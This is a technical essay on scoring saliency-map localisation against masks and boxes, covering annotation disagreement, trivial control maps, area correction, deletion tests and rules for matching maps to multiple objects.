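When annotators work carefully on clear objects, their outlines differ very little. Zimmermann, Szeto and Ratle (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty in Polygon Annotation*, had several people outline the same 24 objects from COCO with instructions to be exact to the pixel. They combined the outlines of each object into a consensus outline and measured how far each individual outline lay from it. The average distance was 0.52 pixels, and it fell to 0.41 when the annotators repeated the task after discussing the results with a reviewer.

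An outline drawn half a pixel too far out on every side has an IoU with the true shape of 0.91 for a square of 20 by 20 pixels and 0.98 for one of 100 by 100. An error this small matters only for tiny objects. But ordinary annotations probably differ more, because the objects in the test had no holes and little in front of them, and the measurement method tends to underestimate the distance between outlines.

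After the review, disagreement persisted where contrast was low or the outline curved sharply, such as round a person's head and below the legs. The tips of ears, feet and tails also curve sharply, and a single tip can determine where one side of a box goes, so the box may shift by several pixels even if most of the outline is accurate.

Larger differences appear when annotators follow different instructions. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues, 2023) compares COCO with Sama-COCO, a re-annotation of all 123,287 COCO training and validation images. Sama-COCO's annotators had to keep background out of the outlines and, where possible, label individual objects instead of crowds. Their outlines have almost twice as many corner points as the originals.

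Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two versions by treating one set of annotations as predictions and scoring it against the other. They used mean average precision (mAP), the standard COCO detection score, which averages over overlap criteria from 0.5 to 0.95. Two identical sets would score 100.

| Annotations treated as predictions | Scored against | Boxes | Boxes, criterion 0.5 only | Masks |
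|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Sama-COCO | 47.0 | 62.4 | 41.0 |
| Sama-COCO | COCO | 48.3 | 64.1 | 41.7 |

Even at a criterion of 0.5, more than a third of the possible score is missing. Ordinary differences in tightness would rarely make a box fail that criterion, so much of the loss must come from objects that appear in only one set or that the two sets divide differently. The scores therefore don't mean that the average box is half wrong. The further drop from 62.4 to 47.0, however, shows that many boxes agree only loosely. Small objects do worst, with box scores of 33.0 and 35.6, compared with 65.4 and 63.6 for large ones.

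The two sets aren't fully independent, because the new annotators started from the old outlines and could keep them. Annotators who started without outlines might have agreed less.

Some masks differ because the datasets define objects differently. When a person wears a tie, COCO includes the tie in the person's mask, whereas Sama-COCO excludes it. A "person" map that peaks on the tie would be a hit with COCO's masks and a miss with Sama-COCO's, unless the peak fell within a tolerance margin. The person's tight box is the same in both datasets. Zimmermann and colleagues say that neither dataset is better, which is fair, since the right mask depends on whether the tie should count as part of the person.

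They also trained the same detection network on each set and scored both versions on both sets. The table gives the results for boxes.

| Network trained on | Scored on COCO | Scored on Sama-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Sama-COCO | 38.4 | 40.9 |

Each network wins by almost two points on the annotations it was trained on. The networks are object detectors, not saliency maps, but the result shows that changing the annotation style can reverse their ranking on the same photographs.

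Other re-annotations have also improved on COCO's labels. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) presents COCO-ReM, a version with finer mask edges and many objects that the original annotators left out. Its validation set has 40,689 annotated objects, compared with 36,781 in the original. A missing annotation has a larger effect than a loose one, since a map that correctly peaks on an unlabelled chair counts as a miss. *COCONut* (2024) presents another set of masks and shows examples in which they are closer to an expert's than COCO's are. These examples illustrate the kinds of error that occur but do not measure how common they are.

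For ImageNet, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected masks for about 26,000 images. Hired workers outlined whole objects and 18 attributes, such as horns, wheels and floppy ears. To check quality, about 5% of the images they were given already had reference masks. The workers' attribute masks had an average IoU of 0.745 with these, even though every worker had passed a segmentation test. Attributes are smaller and vaguer than whole objects, so agreement on whole objects is probably higher. But a saliency map with an IoU of 0.75 against a mask of a tail or a mane may match it about as well as a second person's mask would.

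Software can also draw the masks. Choe and colleagues used a segmentation network to make masks for the 1,000 bird photographs they had collected for tuning. On the test images, which have manual masks, the network's masks reached a PxAP of 89.0. Choe and colleagues describe this as close to human annotation. Such masks are good enough for choosing settings, but an exact map of the bird would still lose some points against them.

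Errors in box size matter more when they all go in the same direction. If some boxes are too large and others too small, many of the errors cancel out when two methods are compared on thousands of images. Consistently loose boxes give an advantage on every image to the map that spills outside the object, so adding images only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### When the mask records an instruction

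Some masks mark the region that an editing program was asked to change, which may not be the region it actually changed. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a classifier that detects AI-generated product photographs and tested saliency maps on locally edited photographs. For each of 368 edits, they had the original photograph, the edited version and a mask of the region that the editing tool was supposed to change. They compared the two photographs pixel by pixel to measure how much of the change lay outside the mask.

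The last column of the table gives the energy ratio that a perfect map would get if it put equal saliency on every changed pixel. This ratio is the share of changed pixels that lie inside the mask.

| Editing tool | Edits | Median share of the changed area outside the mask | Energy ratio of the perfect map at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 183 | 34.5% | 0.655 |
| flux | 135 | 1.14% | 0.989 |
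| bria | 50 | 0.19% | 0.998 |

With gpt-image-2, a map that shows exactly what changed would typically lose a third of its energy ratio because part of the change falls outside the mask. In 37 of the 368 edits, most of the change falls outside it, so even this perfect map would have a ratio below 0.5. The median loss over all tools is 17.5%, which doesn't describe any single tool well, so Kuturin and colleagues are right to name the tool used for each localisation result.

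The large gap may come partly from the kind of edit, because the gpt-image-2 edits insert an object into a scene, while the other two tools repaint the inside of a mask. The files had also gone through lossy compression, which makes the exact edge of a change uncertain. Neither point changes the consequence for scoring, because the mask is still a poor outline of the change in the gpt-image-2 edits.

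Kuturin and colleagues also found that their scoring program had misplaced the saliency maps. Their classifier receives only a central square of each photograph, but the program had stretched the map over the full frame. Correcting the placement raised one method's pointing accuracy from 36.4% to 53.0% and its energy ratio from 0.171 to 0.234, with no change to the map or the classifier. This error is easy to miss because it doesn't affect square photographs.

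### Loose boxes in training

One finding could easily be mistaken for evidence that loose boxes do no harm to the energy ratio. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained image classifiers to get the class right and, at the same time, to keep their saliency inside the annotated boxes. They compared several ways of measuring the second goal during training, including these two:

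- The L1 loss is the average difference between the map, scaled to a maximum of 1, and a pattern that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. It is lowest when the map is uniformly high over the entire box.
- The Energy loss is the energy ratio with a minus sign. It is lowest when all the saliency is inside the box, wherever in the box that may be.

They then enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50%. The energy ratio and IoU stayed almost the same for models trained with the Energy loss, but became markedly worse for those trained with the L1 loss. This difference follows from the formulas, because the L1 loss pushes saliency onto the extra background in a larger box, whereas the Energy loss lets the model keep its saliency on the object.

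This experiment tested loose boxes in training, not in scoring. It shows that a model can learn to concentrate its saliency on objects even if its training boxes are too large, but not that the energy ratio is reliable when the scoring boxes are too large. For a finished map, enlarging the scoring box can only raise the energy ratio, which rises from 0.676 to 0.843 in the example.

In the same experiments, the best training loss depended on whether saliency was scored against boxes or masks. Models trained with the L1 loss nearly always had the best IoU with the boxes for a given classification quality. But some of the PASCAL VOC test images also have masks, which Rao and colleagues used to measure how much of the saliency inside each box was on the object itself. By this measure, the Energy loss beat the L1 loss for every model and setting. The L1 loss had evidently raised IoU partly by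 spreading saliency over the background inside the boxes.

That measure is easy to calculate wherever both a box and a mask are available. In the example, the box contains a total saliency of 10.95 and the mask contains 10.1, so 92% of the saliency inside the box is on the object. If the saliency were spread evenly over the box, the share would equal the fill ratio, 72%.

### Choosing between masks and boxes

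Masks are better than boxes for measuring whether saliency is on an object. With a mask, a map gets no credit for saliency on the background in the corners of a box, and the score of a perfect map doesn't depend on the object's shape. Boxes are available for many more images, and a larger test set reduces random error, but adding images can't correct a bias that occurs in every box.

Boxes also penalise coarse maps less than masks do. A 14 by 14 class activation map of a 224 by 224 pixel image has one value per 16 by 16 pixel block before enlargement, so it can't follow the spokes of a bicycle wheel. Scored against a mask, it loses points for its low resolution as well as for any error in location. The resolution penalty is appropriate if a doctor needs the exact edge of a lesion, but not if somebody only wants to know which of two animals the classifier responded to.

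The best argument for boxes is that a classifier may legitimately use an object's surroundings. Moayeri and colleagues found that their models often relied on water to recognise ships and on branches to recognise birds. A faithful map of such a model highlights the water, which is scored as an error against a mask of the ship. A box round the ship usually includes some of that water.

Choe and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a photograph of a duck divided into six patches. They assign each patch a probability that it comes from a duck picture: 0.8 for the head, 0.7 for each of two body patches, 0.4 for the water, 0.3 for the feet and 0.1 for a patch of dirt. Water is a better clue than feet because ducks are often photographed on it. At a threshold of 0.35, the map includes the water and leaves out the feet. It shares three patches with the duck, and the two regions together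 cover five, so IoU against the mask is 0.6. If the duck's box also contained the water patch, IoU against the box would be 4/5 = 0.8.

No threshold can separate this duck from its background, even though we assume the probabilities are correct. The mask-based score of 0.6 accurately measures localisation, but the 0.4 shortfall from a perfect score does not indicate a fault in the map.

A box is a crude way of allowing for context, however. Saliency on water that the classifier used gets the same credit as saliency on any other background in the box, and saliency on useful context outside the box gets none. The amount of background in the box depends on the object's shape, so a box round a ship with a tall mast includes a large area of sky. A box can also give credit for a misleading clue. Rao and colleagues show a classifier that treats a person as evidence for a bicycle. A box round a bicycle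 with someone on it contains the rider's legs, so saliency on the legs would count as correct, although relying on the rider is the kind of mistake that a saliency map should help to find.

It would be more precise to annotate the relevant context separately and report how much saliency falls on it. Where that is too expensive, a test with both masks and boxes can at least report the energy ratio for each. In the example, the ratios are 0.623 for the mask and 0.676 for the box, so about 5% of all saliency is on background inside the box. To handle uncertain edges, Kuturin and colleagues similarly report the share of saliency in the core of the mask, in a narrow ring along its edge and in the rest of the image. The ring's radius is 1% of the image's shorter side, which can allow for small errors in an outline but not for an edit that extends far beyond its mask.

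## Annotated area, object position and the scores of maps that ignore the model

The mask in the example covers 18% of the image, the tight box 25% and the widened box 49%. A uniform map, which has the same value at every pixel, therefore has energy ratios of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.49 against them. This map is a trivial control, meaning that it is made without using the model. An energy ratio of 0.6 is good if the object fills a fifth of the image, but a uniform map would score higher if the object filled two thirds. A raw score therefore means little without the score of a control on the same images.

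### What a map scores without any information

Let $a$ be the fraction of the image area that is annotated. A uniform map has an energy ratio of $a$. A random point lands on the annotation with probability $a$, so its expected pointing accuracy over a dataset is the average of $a$, or more if there is a tolerance margin. Highlighting the whole image gives a CAM IoU of $a$, because the overlap is the annotation and the union is the image.

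Highlighting a random share $q$ of the pixels gives a lower IoU, roughly

$$\frac{qa}{q+a-qa}$$

which rises with $q$ and reaches $a$ only when $q$ is 1. In the example, 24 random pixels would include about six in the tight box, for an IoU of 6/43 = 0.14. The 24 pixels that the map highlights at τ = 0.2 score 0.581.

For photographs, a blob at the image centre is a stronger control than a uniform map, because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. Suppose a control spreads all its saliency evenly over the central 4 by 4 pixels of the example (rows and columns 4 to 7). Nine of these 16 pixels fall in the tight box.

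| Map | Pointing | Energy ratio | CAM IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Hit with probability 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Central square | Hit at the exact centre | 0.563 | 0.281 |
| Example map, τ = 0.2 | Hit | 0.676 | 0.581 |

The example map's energy ratio is 0.43 above the uniform map's but only 0.11 above the central square's. Its lead over the square is much larger on CAM IoU, because the square is too small to cover the object. The example map and the square get the same pointing result.

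### Correcting for area

A simple rescaling puts the uniform map at 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. With $s$ for the score,

$$\frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

For the example and its tight box, the rescaled energy ratio is (0.676 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.568. The same formula works for CAM IoU, since a map that highlights the whole image also scores $a$ on that metric.

| Annotation | $a$ | Energy ratio | Rescaled | CAM IoU at τ = 0.2 | Rescaled |
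|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.18 | 0.623 | 0.541 | 0.615 | 0.531 |
| Tight box | 0.25 | 0.676 | 0.568 | 0.581 | 0.441 |
| Widened box | 0.49 | 0.843 | 0.691 | 0.490 | 0.000 |

The correction removes the effect of area on a uniform map's score, but not the effect of a loose box on that of a real saliency map. Widening the box still raises the energy ratio from 0.568 to 0.691 and lowers CAM's IoU, which ends up no higher than the IoU from highlighting the entire image.

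A little algebra shows why. The rescaled energy ratio equals

$$1-\frac{\text{mean saliency outside the annotation}}{\text{mean saliency of the whole image}}$$

With the tight box, the pixels outside have a mean of 0.07 and the whole image has a mean of 0.162. The wider box also includes the six pixels at 0.3 just beyond the tight box's edge, so only the faint background remains outside and the outside mean falls to 0.05. The whole-image mean stays the same, so the score rises. This will happen whenever saliency fades with distance from the object, as it does in most maps.

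A few large objects can dominate the mean rescaled score, because the lowest possible score is $-a/(1-a)$, which is −0.11 when the object fills a tenth of the image but −4 when it fills four fifths. For example, if one image has $a$ = 0.1 and an energy ratio of 0.4, and another has $a$ = 0.8 and a ratio of 0.7, their rescaled scores are 0.33 and −0.5, which average to −0.08. Averaging the ratios and the areas before rescaling gives 0.18. A uniform map scores 0, so the order of averaging and rescaling determines whether the method scores above or below it in this example. A paper that uses the correction therefore has to state that order.

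Replacing $a$ in the formula with the score of a stronger control shows how much of the possible improvement over that control a method achieves. With the central square as the control, the example's energy ratio of 0.676 becomes only 0.26.

### Pointing at the centre of the photograph

When Zhang and colleagues introduced the pointing game, they included a centre control, which always points at the middle of the image. It hit the named object in 69.5% of cases on PASCAL VOC 2007, averaged over classes. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) got 69.6% for the same control with TorchRay's version of the game.

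Because large objects make the game trivial, Zhang and colleagues also report results on a difficult subset for each class. It contains images in which the boxes of that class (or its masks, on COCO) cover less than a quarter of the image in total and at least one other class is present. The first condition makes the game harder for the controls. The second means that a map can point to an object of the wrong class. On images with a single class, a map that highlights any object would do well.

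The centre point scores 42.6% on the VOC subset, or 42.4% in the TorchRay version. This is far more than a random point would score, since less than a quarter of each image is annotated. The 15-pixel margin explains part of the difference, and the habit of centring objects probably explains most of the rest.

The table gives results for the GoogLeNet network. The figure in brackets is each method's gain over the centre control, as a share of the largest possible gain. Deconvolution is an older method that runs the network's operations backwards. The contrastive method is the one that subtracts the map for "not an elephant".

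| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| Deconvolution | 74.3% (16%) | 49.4% (12%) | 35.7% (11%) | 27.9% (11%) |
| CAM | 80.8% (37%) | 61.9% (34%) | 41.6% (19%) | 35.0% (19%) |
| Contrastive | 85.1% (51%) | 72.3% (52%) | 53.8% (36%) | 48.3% (36%) |

The contrastive method's raw score on VOC is about 13 points lower on the difficult images than on all images, but the share in brackets hardly changes. On this network, the score therefore falls about as much as one would expect from the drop in the control. With VGG16 on VOC, however, the share rises from 34% on all images to 42% on the difficult ones.

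Some published methods score lower than always choosing the image centre. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the class score back through the network, reached 68.1% on VOC with a smaller network called CNN-S, 1.4 points below the centre control. Without that comparison, 68.1% might look like a decent result. On COCO, the same method and type of network beat the centre by almost 5 points, so the maps do contain information about the objects. On VOC, that information is not enough to beat the control, which benefits from photographers' habit of placing objects near the centre.

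Elliott and colleagues also found that preprocessing alone could raise a method's score above that of the centre control. On VOC images at their original size, deconvolution scored 67.5% and the centre scored 69.6%. When they enlarged the images by half before making the maps, deconvolution scored 75.0%, while the centre stayed at 69.6% because enlarging an image does not move its centre relative to the objects. Extremal perturbations, which search for the part of the image with the largest effect on the output, had the highest score at the original size, 88.0%, but fell to 86.4% on the enlarged images.

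For boxes and whole maps, Choe and colleagues use a central Gaussian, a blob that is highest at the image centre and fades equally in all directions. Its width doesn't matter, because each score uses either the best threshold or all thresholds.

| Dataset and score | Central Gaussian | CAM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MaxBoxAccV2 | 48.9 | 62.4 |
| CUB, PxAP | 55.9 | 70.8 |
| OpenImages, PxAP | 46.7 | 60.5 |

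The Gaussian is a stronger baseline than it looks. On ImageNet, choosing the best τ amounts to choosing the size of one central box for all images, and MaxBoxAccV2 allows a different size for each overlap criterion. The comparison is fair because CAM's τ is chosen in the same way. CAM's lead of about 14 points on each dataset is good evidence that it finds objects, but a score of 62.4 alone would exaggerate how much the network contributed.

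Other methods scored below the Gaussian in at least one test. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 44.9 on OpenImages when combined with guided backpropagation, compared with 46.7 for the Gaussian. GC-Net, which predicts a shape round the object directly, beat the Gaussian on ImageNet on average over three networks but scored just below it with one of them, Inception. CAM scored 45.0 on CUB under MaxBoxAccV2, compared with 54.4 for the Gaussian, when Choe and colleagues picked its training settings at random instead of tuning them with annotated images. They attribute this to the dataset, where most of the birds are in the middle of the picture.

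### When an edge map wins

The centre of the image isn't always the best guess. Kuturin and colleagues used edited product photographs to test three controls that don't use the detector: random noise, a blob at the centre, and an edge map, which marks sharp changes in the photograph. The table compares these controls with three other maps on 200 edited photographs. The region ensemble, their own method, combines three maps over patches of similar pixels. Raw attention shows the weights that the network uses to combine parts of the image.

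| Map | Pointing accuracy | Energy ratio | PxAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| Image centre | 0.560 | 0.216 | 0.462 |
| Edge map | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.287 | 0.256 |
| Raw attention | 0.475 | 0.280 | 0.387 |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.226 | 0.466 |

The edge map has the best pointing accuracy of any map that covers all 200 photographs. RISE scored 0.800, but on only five photographs, because its other maps had no positive saliency. Kuturin and colleagues rightly don't rank it.

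The edge map correctly located the object in nine more of the 200 photographs than occlusion did, which is too small a difference to show that edges are better at locating objects. But because the edge map ignores the model, its score means that occlusion's 0.605 can't count as evidence of anything the detector has learned. Inserted objects may have sharper outlines than their surroundings, in which case edges would locate them well in these photographs but poorly in a forest.

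The highest-scoring control also depends on the score used. The edge control scores highest on pointing and energy ratio, but the centre control scores highest on PxAP, where it matches the region ensemble. A paper that reported only the centre control would make occlusion look best on pointing, and one that reported only random noise would make nearly every method look good.

The random map's energy ratio suggests that the masks cover about 17% of the picture on average, so a random peak should hit about 34 of the 200 masks. It hit only 15, which would be unlikely if each photograph had its own noise. The software may have reused the same noise pattern, which would test a single point 200 times. Calculating the average area fraction directly avoids this problem, because it gives the expected score of a random point without sampling.

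### Small and large objects

Wang and colleagues limited the effect of area in their Score-CAM evaluation by excluding images where the object fills more than half the frame, which keeps a uniform map's energy ratio at or below 0.5 on every image. But the scores still depend on how large the remaining boxes are. If the boxes cover 15% of the image on average, RISE's 36.3% becomes 0.25 after rescaling the averages, and Score-CAM's 63.7% becomes 0.57. If they cover 30%, the figures are 0.09 and 0.48, and RISE would be only slightly better than a uniform map.

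Another way is to report AUC-IoU separately for each object size, as Aksoy did for skin lesions. The small lesions cover up to 6.9% of the image and the large ones at least 14.4%. A control that highlights every pixel at every threshold scores $0.9a$, so the last row uses these size limits to give limits on its score.

| Method | Small (133) | Medium (160) | Large (207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
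| LIME | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Guided IG | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| Vanilla IG | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.087 |
| Every pixel highlighted | at most 0.063 | 0.06 to 0.13 | at least 0.129 |

Grad-CAM's score rises from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, which Aksoy reports as a 269% improvement. Part of that rise would occur without any model, since the control's score also at least doubles between the two groups. Grad-CAM's score more than doubles, so it probably locates large lesions better. In this network its grid is 14 by 14, and a small lesion covers fewer than 14 of the 196 cells, so the coarse grid may account for some of the difference.

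The control also changes how the other rows should be read. Blur IG scores 0.096 on both small and large lesions, which is clearly above the control on small lesions but clearly below it on large ones. Guided IG and vanilla IG also fall below the control on large lesions. This doesn't prove that their maps are useless, because AUC-IoU also depends on how a map spreads its values. But given the control's score, an AUC-IoU of 0.12 on large lesions doesn't show that a map localises well.

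Comparing methods within one size group avoids most of this, because they are all scored against the same masks. These within-group rankings change with lesion size. Blur IG is second of seven on small lesions and sixth on large ones, while Grad-CAM moves from sixth to third. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many lesions of each size the test set contains, and a clinic that cares mainly about small lesions should ignore the average.

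Kuturin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they split their edits by size. On the 58 small edits, their region ensemble had a higher PxAP than the centre control (0.336 against 0.290). On the eight largest edits, the centre control scored much higher than the ensemble (0.925 against 0.743). Eight photographs are too few for a precise estimate, but the direction is expected, because an edit that fills most of the picture nearly always covers the middle.

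### What a high score shows about the model

People who only want to find objects can rely on a localisation score if it is higher than the scores of control maps that ignore the model. The score is harder to interpret as evidence about the model, which is what a saliency map is supposed to explain.

Localisation can reasonably serve as a check on faithfulness, but a low score doesn't show whether the fault lies in the map or the classifier. A classifier that recognises dogs in many different settings probably relies on the dogs, so if its map for "dog" highlights the sofa, either the map or the classifier is wrong. Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet and a map for "skis" that peaks on the poles. They think the network had learned to rely on things that often appear together. If so, the pointing game counts two faithful maps as misses.

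A map can score highly without containing any information about the model. One control, a blob at the centre of the image, scores 69.5% on VOC, yet it has no faithfulness because it would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier.

Deletion tests try to measure faithfulness more directly. The tester removes the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and records how far the model's output falls. Kuturin and colleagues did this by blurring regions in order of their saliency, then compared the average drop with the drop for a random map. The results on the 200 edited photographs don't follow the localisation scores:

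- Occlusion beat the random map by 0.176, with a 95% interval from 0.139 to 0.220. Its PxAP was only 0.256, far below the centre's 0.462.
- The centre had the second-highest PxAP of all the maps, but its advantage in the deletion test was 0.037, with an interval from −0.055 to 0.098. That is no clear advantage.
- A fast method that splits the network's pooled features into contributions from each patch beat the random map by 0.045, with an interval above zero. Its PxAP was 0.138, worse than random noise.

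On 60 fully generated images, blurring the centre even had less effect than blurring random regions.

One reason for the mismatch is that the detector recognised only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fakes. In the other 125, there is little reason to expect a faithful map to highlight the edit, because the edit didn't lead the detector to classify the photograph as fake. A high localisation score on those photographs may well be a sign that the map is unfaithful. Kuturin and colleagues also report scores that count every missed edit as zero. The PxAP of the centre blob then drops from 0.462 to 0.175, although the blob hasn't changed, so these scores measure the detector more than the maps.

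The deletion test also has weaknesses. Occlusion blurs parts of the image, so a deletion test that does the same may favour it. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced regions with an average colour in a test on an earlier detector, the advantage of their region-based maps changed sign. That detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the maps beat the random one on it, whereas 12 of 17 did on the later detector. A map can therefore fail the deletion test because the model hardly reacts to the image, regardless of the map's quality.

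Elliott and colleagues give further evidence that such tests need controls as much as localisation does. They ran a deletion test, where a lower score is better, and an insertion test, where a higher score is better. The insertion test restores the most salient pixels to a blurred image. One of their controls doesn't use the classifier and measures only how much each pixel changes when the photograph is blurred.

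| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur difference (control) | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| NormGrad | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The control scores better than the plain gradient on both tests and better than extremal perturbations on deletion. NormGrad, which combines gradients and feature maps at each position, has the best deletion score in this table but scores just below the control on insertion. Blurring a map also improves one score and worsens the other. For the method that Elliott and colleagues propose, a wide blur raises insertion from 0.54 to 0.63 but worsens deletion from 0.07 to 0.12. So when localisation and a deletion test disagree, the deletion test isn't necessarily right.

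A simpler check is to replace the model's trained weights with untrained ones and see whether the map changes. Elliott and colleagues did this layer by layer, from the output backwards. In the images they show, the saliency spread from the relevant objects to other objects and textured areas, then largely disappeared. A central blob or an edge map would not have changed. This check can detect a map that ignores the model, but passing it doesn't show that the map correctly identifies the pixels that mattered.

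The best defence of localisation is that researchers can choose inputs in which they know where the evidence lies. Arras and colleagues did this with computer-generated scenes, and Chen and colleagues with synthetic waveforms. Grids that combine images of different classes use the same idea. If the model can get the right answer only from one region, a faithful map has to highlight at least part of that region, so localisation is a fair test.

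The condition is strict, because a model may use evidence that the researchers didn't intend to provide. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues trained to spot generated photographs scored 0.9999 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. Most of the detector's apparent skill had come from traces of the file format, which are spread over the whole picture, so no object mask could have marked where the evidence was.

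## How the number of objects changes the scores

The example image has contained one object so far. Many photographs contain several, so the scorer has to decide which of them a map should match. More instances of the same class raise a different problem from objects of other classes. If a photograph shows five sheep, a map for "sheep" can correctly highlight any of them, but its score depends on how the scorer combines the results for the five. If there is also a dog, the map might highlight the dog instead, a mistake that scorers can't detect using photographs with only sheep.

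### Five matching rules

A matching rule says which annotated instances to compare a map with and how to combine the results. There are at least five:

- **Union:** merge all the instances into one region and score the map against it.
- **Best match:** score the map against each instance separately and keep the highest score.
- **Mean over instances:** score the map against each instance separately and take the average.
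- **Largest component:** keep only the largest connected group of highlighted pixels and score it against the instance it fits best.
- **One-to-one assignment:** treat every connected group as a separate prediction, pair each with at most one instance so that the total IoU is as high as possible, give unpaired instances zero, and average over the instances.

The largest-component and one-to-one rules need groups of highlighted pixels, so they work for IoU but not for pointing accuracy or the energy ratio. The original pointing game uses the union rule. Zhang and colleagues count a hit if the peak lies on any instance of the class, so a map whose peak lies on one sheep in a flock of twenty gets the full score.

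### What each rule allows with n objects

This example compares two maps of an image that contains $n$ separate objects of equal size. The narrow map covers exactly one object, and the full map covers all $n$ exactly. Both spread their saliency evenly over the pixels they cover.

| Rule | IoU, narrow | IoU, full | Energy ratio, narrow | Energy ratio, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1/n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
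| Best match | 1 | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Mean over instances | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Largest component | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| One-to-one | 1/n | 1 | – | – |

Under best match, the narrow map scores higher than the full map, even though it misses every object but one. The full map scores lower because it is compared with one object at a time, so its highlighting on the other objects counts as background. Pointing accuracy is the same for both maps under every rule. Both count as hits under union and best match. With n objects, both score 1/n under the mean, because a single peak can't be on several separate objects.

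The mean rule has a more general problem. Let $H$ be the highlighted region and $A_1,\dots,A_n$ the instances, of any size, as long as they don't overlap. The union of $H$ and an instance is at least as large as $H$, and the overlaps with all the instances together can't exceed $H$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|H\cap A_i|}{|H\cup A_i|}\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|H\cap A_i|}{|H|}\;\le\;1$$

Dividing by $n$ shows that no map can have a mean IoU above $1/n$. Splitting the highlighted region into its connected groups removes this limit, so one-to-one assignment can reach a mean IoU of 1.

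The limit makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. If half the images in a test set have one instance and half have four, the best possible mean IoU is 0.625 when every image has equal weight. If every instance has equal weight, the images with four instances count four times as much and the best possible mean IoU falls to 0.4.

For the energy ratio, the mean rule adds no information when the instances don't overlap. Their separate ratios add up to the union ratio, so the mean is the union ratio divided by $n$.

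The score can also depend on whether annotators label a crowd as one object or as individual people. Sama-COCO's annotators labelled individuals where possible. If ten individual annotations replace one crowd annotation, the upper limit on mean IoU drops from 1 to 0.1, but a union score hardly changes.

When the objects differ in size, union IoU mostly measures the large ones. With one object of 900 pixels and another of 100, a map that covers only the large one scores 0.9, and a map that covers only the small one scores 0.1. One-to-one assignment gives both maps 0.5. Neither result is more correct, since union IoU measures how much of the class the map covers and one-to-one assignment measures how many objects it finds.

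### A second object in the example

The 10 by 10 example now has a second instance, whose box covers rows 8 to 10 and columns 8 to 10. All nine pixels in the box have a saliency of 0.05, so the map doesn't locate the object. The table also shows the scores if the map locates it, with those nine pixels raised to 0.3, assuming that the new group doesn't touch the old one.

| Rule | CAM IoU at τ = 0.2, missed | Found | Energy ratio, missed | Found |
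|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.450 | 0.675 | 0.704 | 0.740 |
| Best match | 0.581 | 0.450 | 0.676 | 0.593 |
| Mean over instances | 0.290 | 0.361 | 0.352 | 0.370 |
| Largest component | 0.581 | 0.581 | – | – |
| One-to-one | 0.290 | 0.790 | – | – |

When the map misses the second object, its IoU is 0.581, 0.450 or 0.290, depending on the rule. Finding that object improves the localisation but lowers both best-match scores. The score rises most under one-to-one assignment.

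The union energy ratio rises from 0.676 with one box to 0.704 with two, even though the map misses the added object. It rises because the two boxes together cover more of the image. A uniform map's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.34 for the same reason, and after correcting for this, the example's score falls slightly, from 0.568 to 0.551.

A second object can also change the first object's score without changing the first object's saliency. Suppose the nine new pixels have a value of 2.0. Dividing the map by its maximum now halves every other value, so the twelve pixels at 0.3 drop to 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2. The group on the first object shrinks to 12 pixels, and its IoU with that object's box falls from 0.581 to 0.480. At this threshold, an object disappears from the mask if its peak is less than a fifth of the map's maximum.

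This may partly explain why Grad-CAM seems to highlight only one of several objects, as Wang and colleagues observe. In their example image, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM highlight all the objects. Wang and colleagues attribute Score-CAM's result to its weights, which depend on the class score and so can respond to every object that the network recognises confidently.

### Neighbouring objects that merge

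Scores that depend on connected groups of pixels can change suddenly when two objects are close together. Suppose two objects, each 20 by 20 pixels, sit side by side with a gap of 4 pixels. A map that highlights exactly these objects produces two groups, and the box round each has an IoU of 1 with its annotation. If a lower threshold adds a strip one pixel high that joins them, the map produces a single group, and the box round it has an IoU of about 0.45 with each annotation.

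| Score | Separate | Joined by four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CAM IoU, union | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| CAM IoU, one-to-one | 1.00 | 0.249 |
| Box IoU, best match | 1.00 | 0.455 |
| Filled box against the union of both annotations | – | 0.909 |

The new box is 44 by 20 pixels, more than twice the size of either object, so it fails the usual IoU criterion of 0.5 for both. If the objects touched corner to corner, the box around them would have an IoU of 0.25 with each. MaxBoxAccV2 draws a box around every group instead of only the largest, which helps when the objects are separate in the mask, but it can't split objects that have merged into one group.

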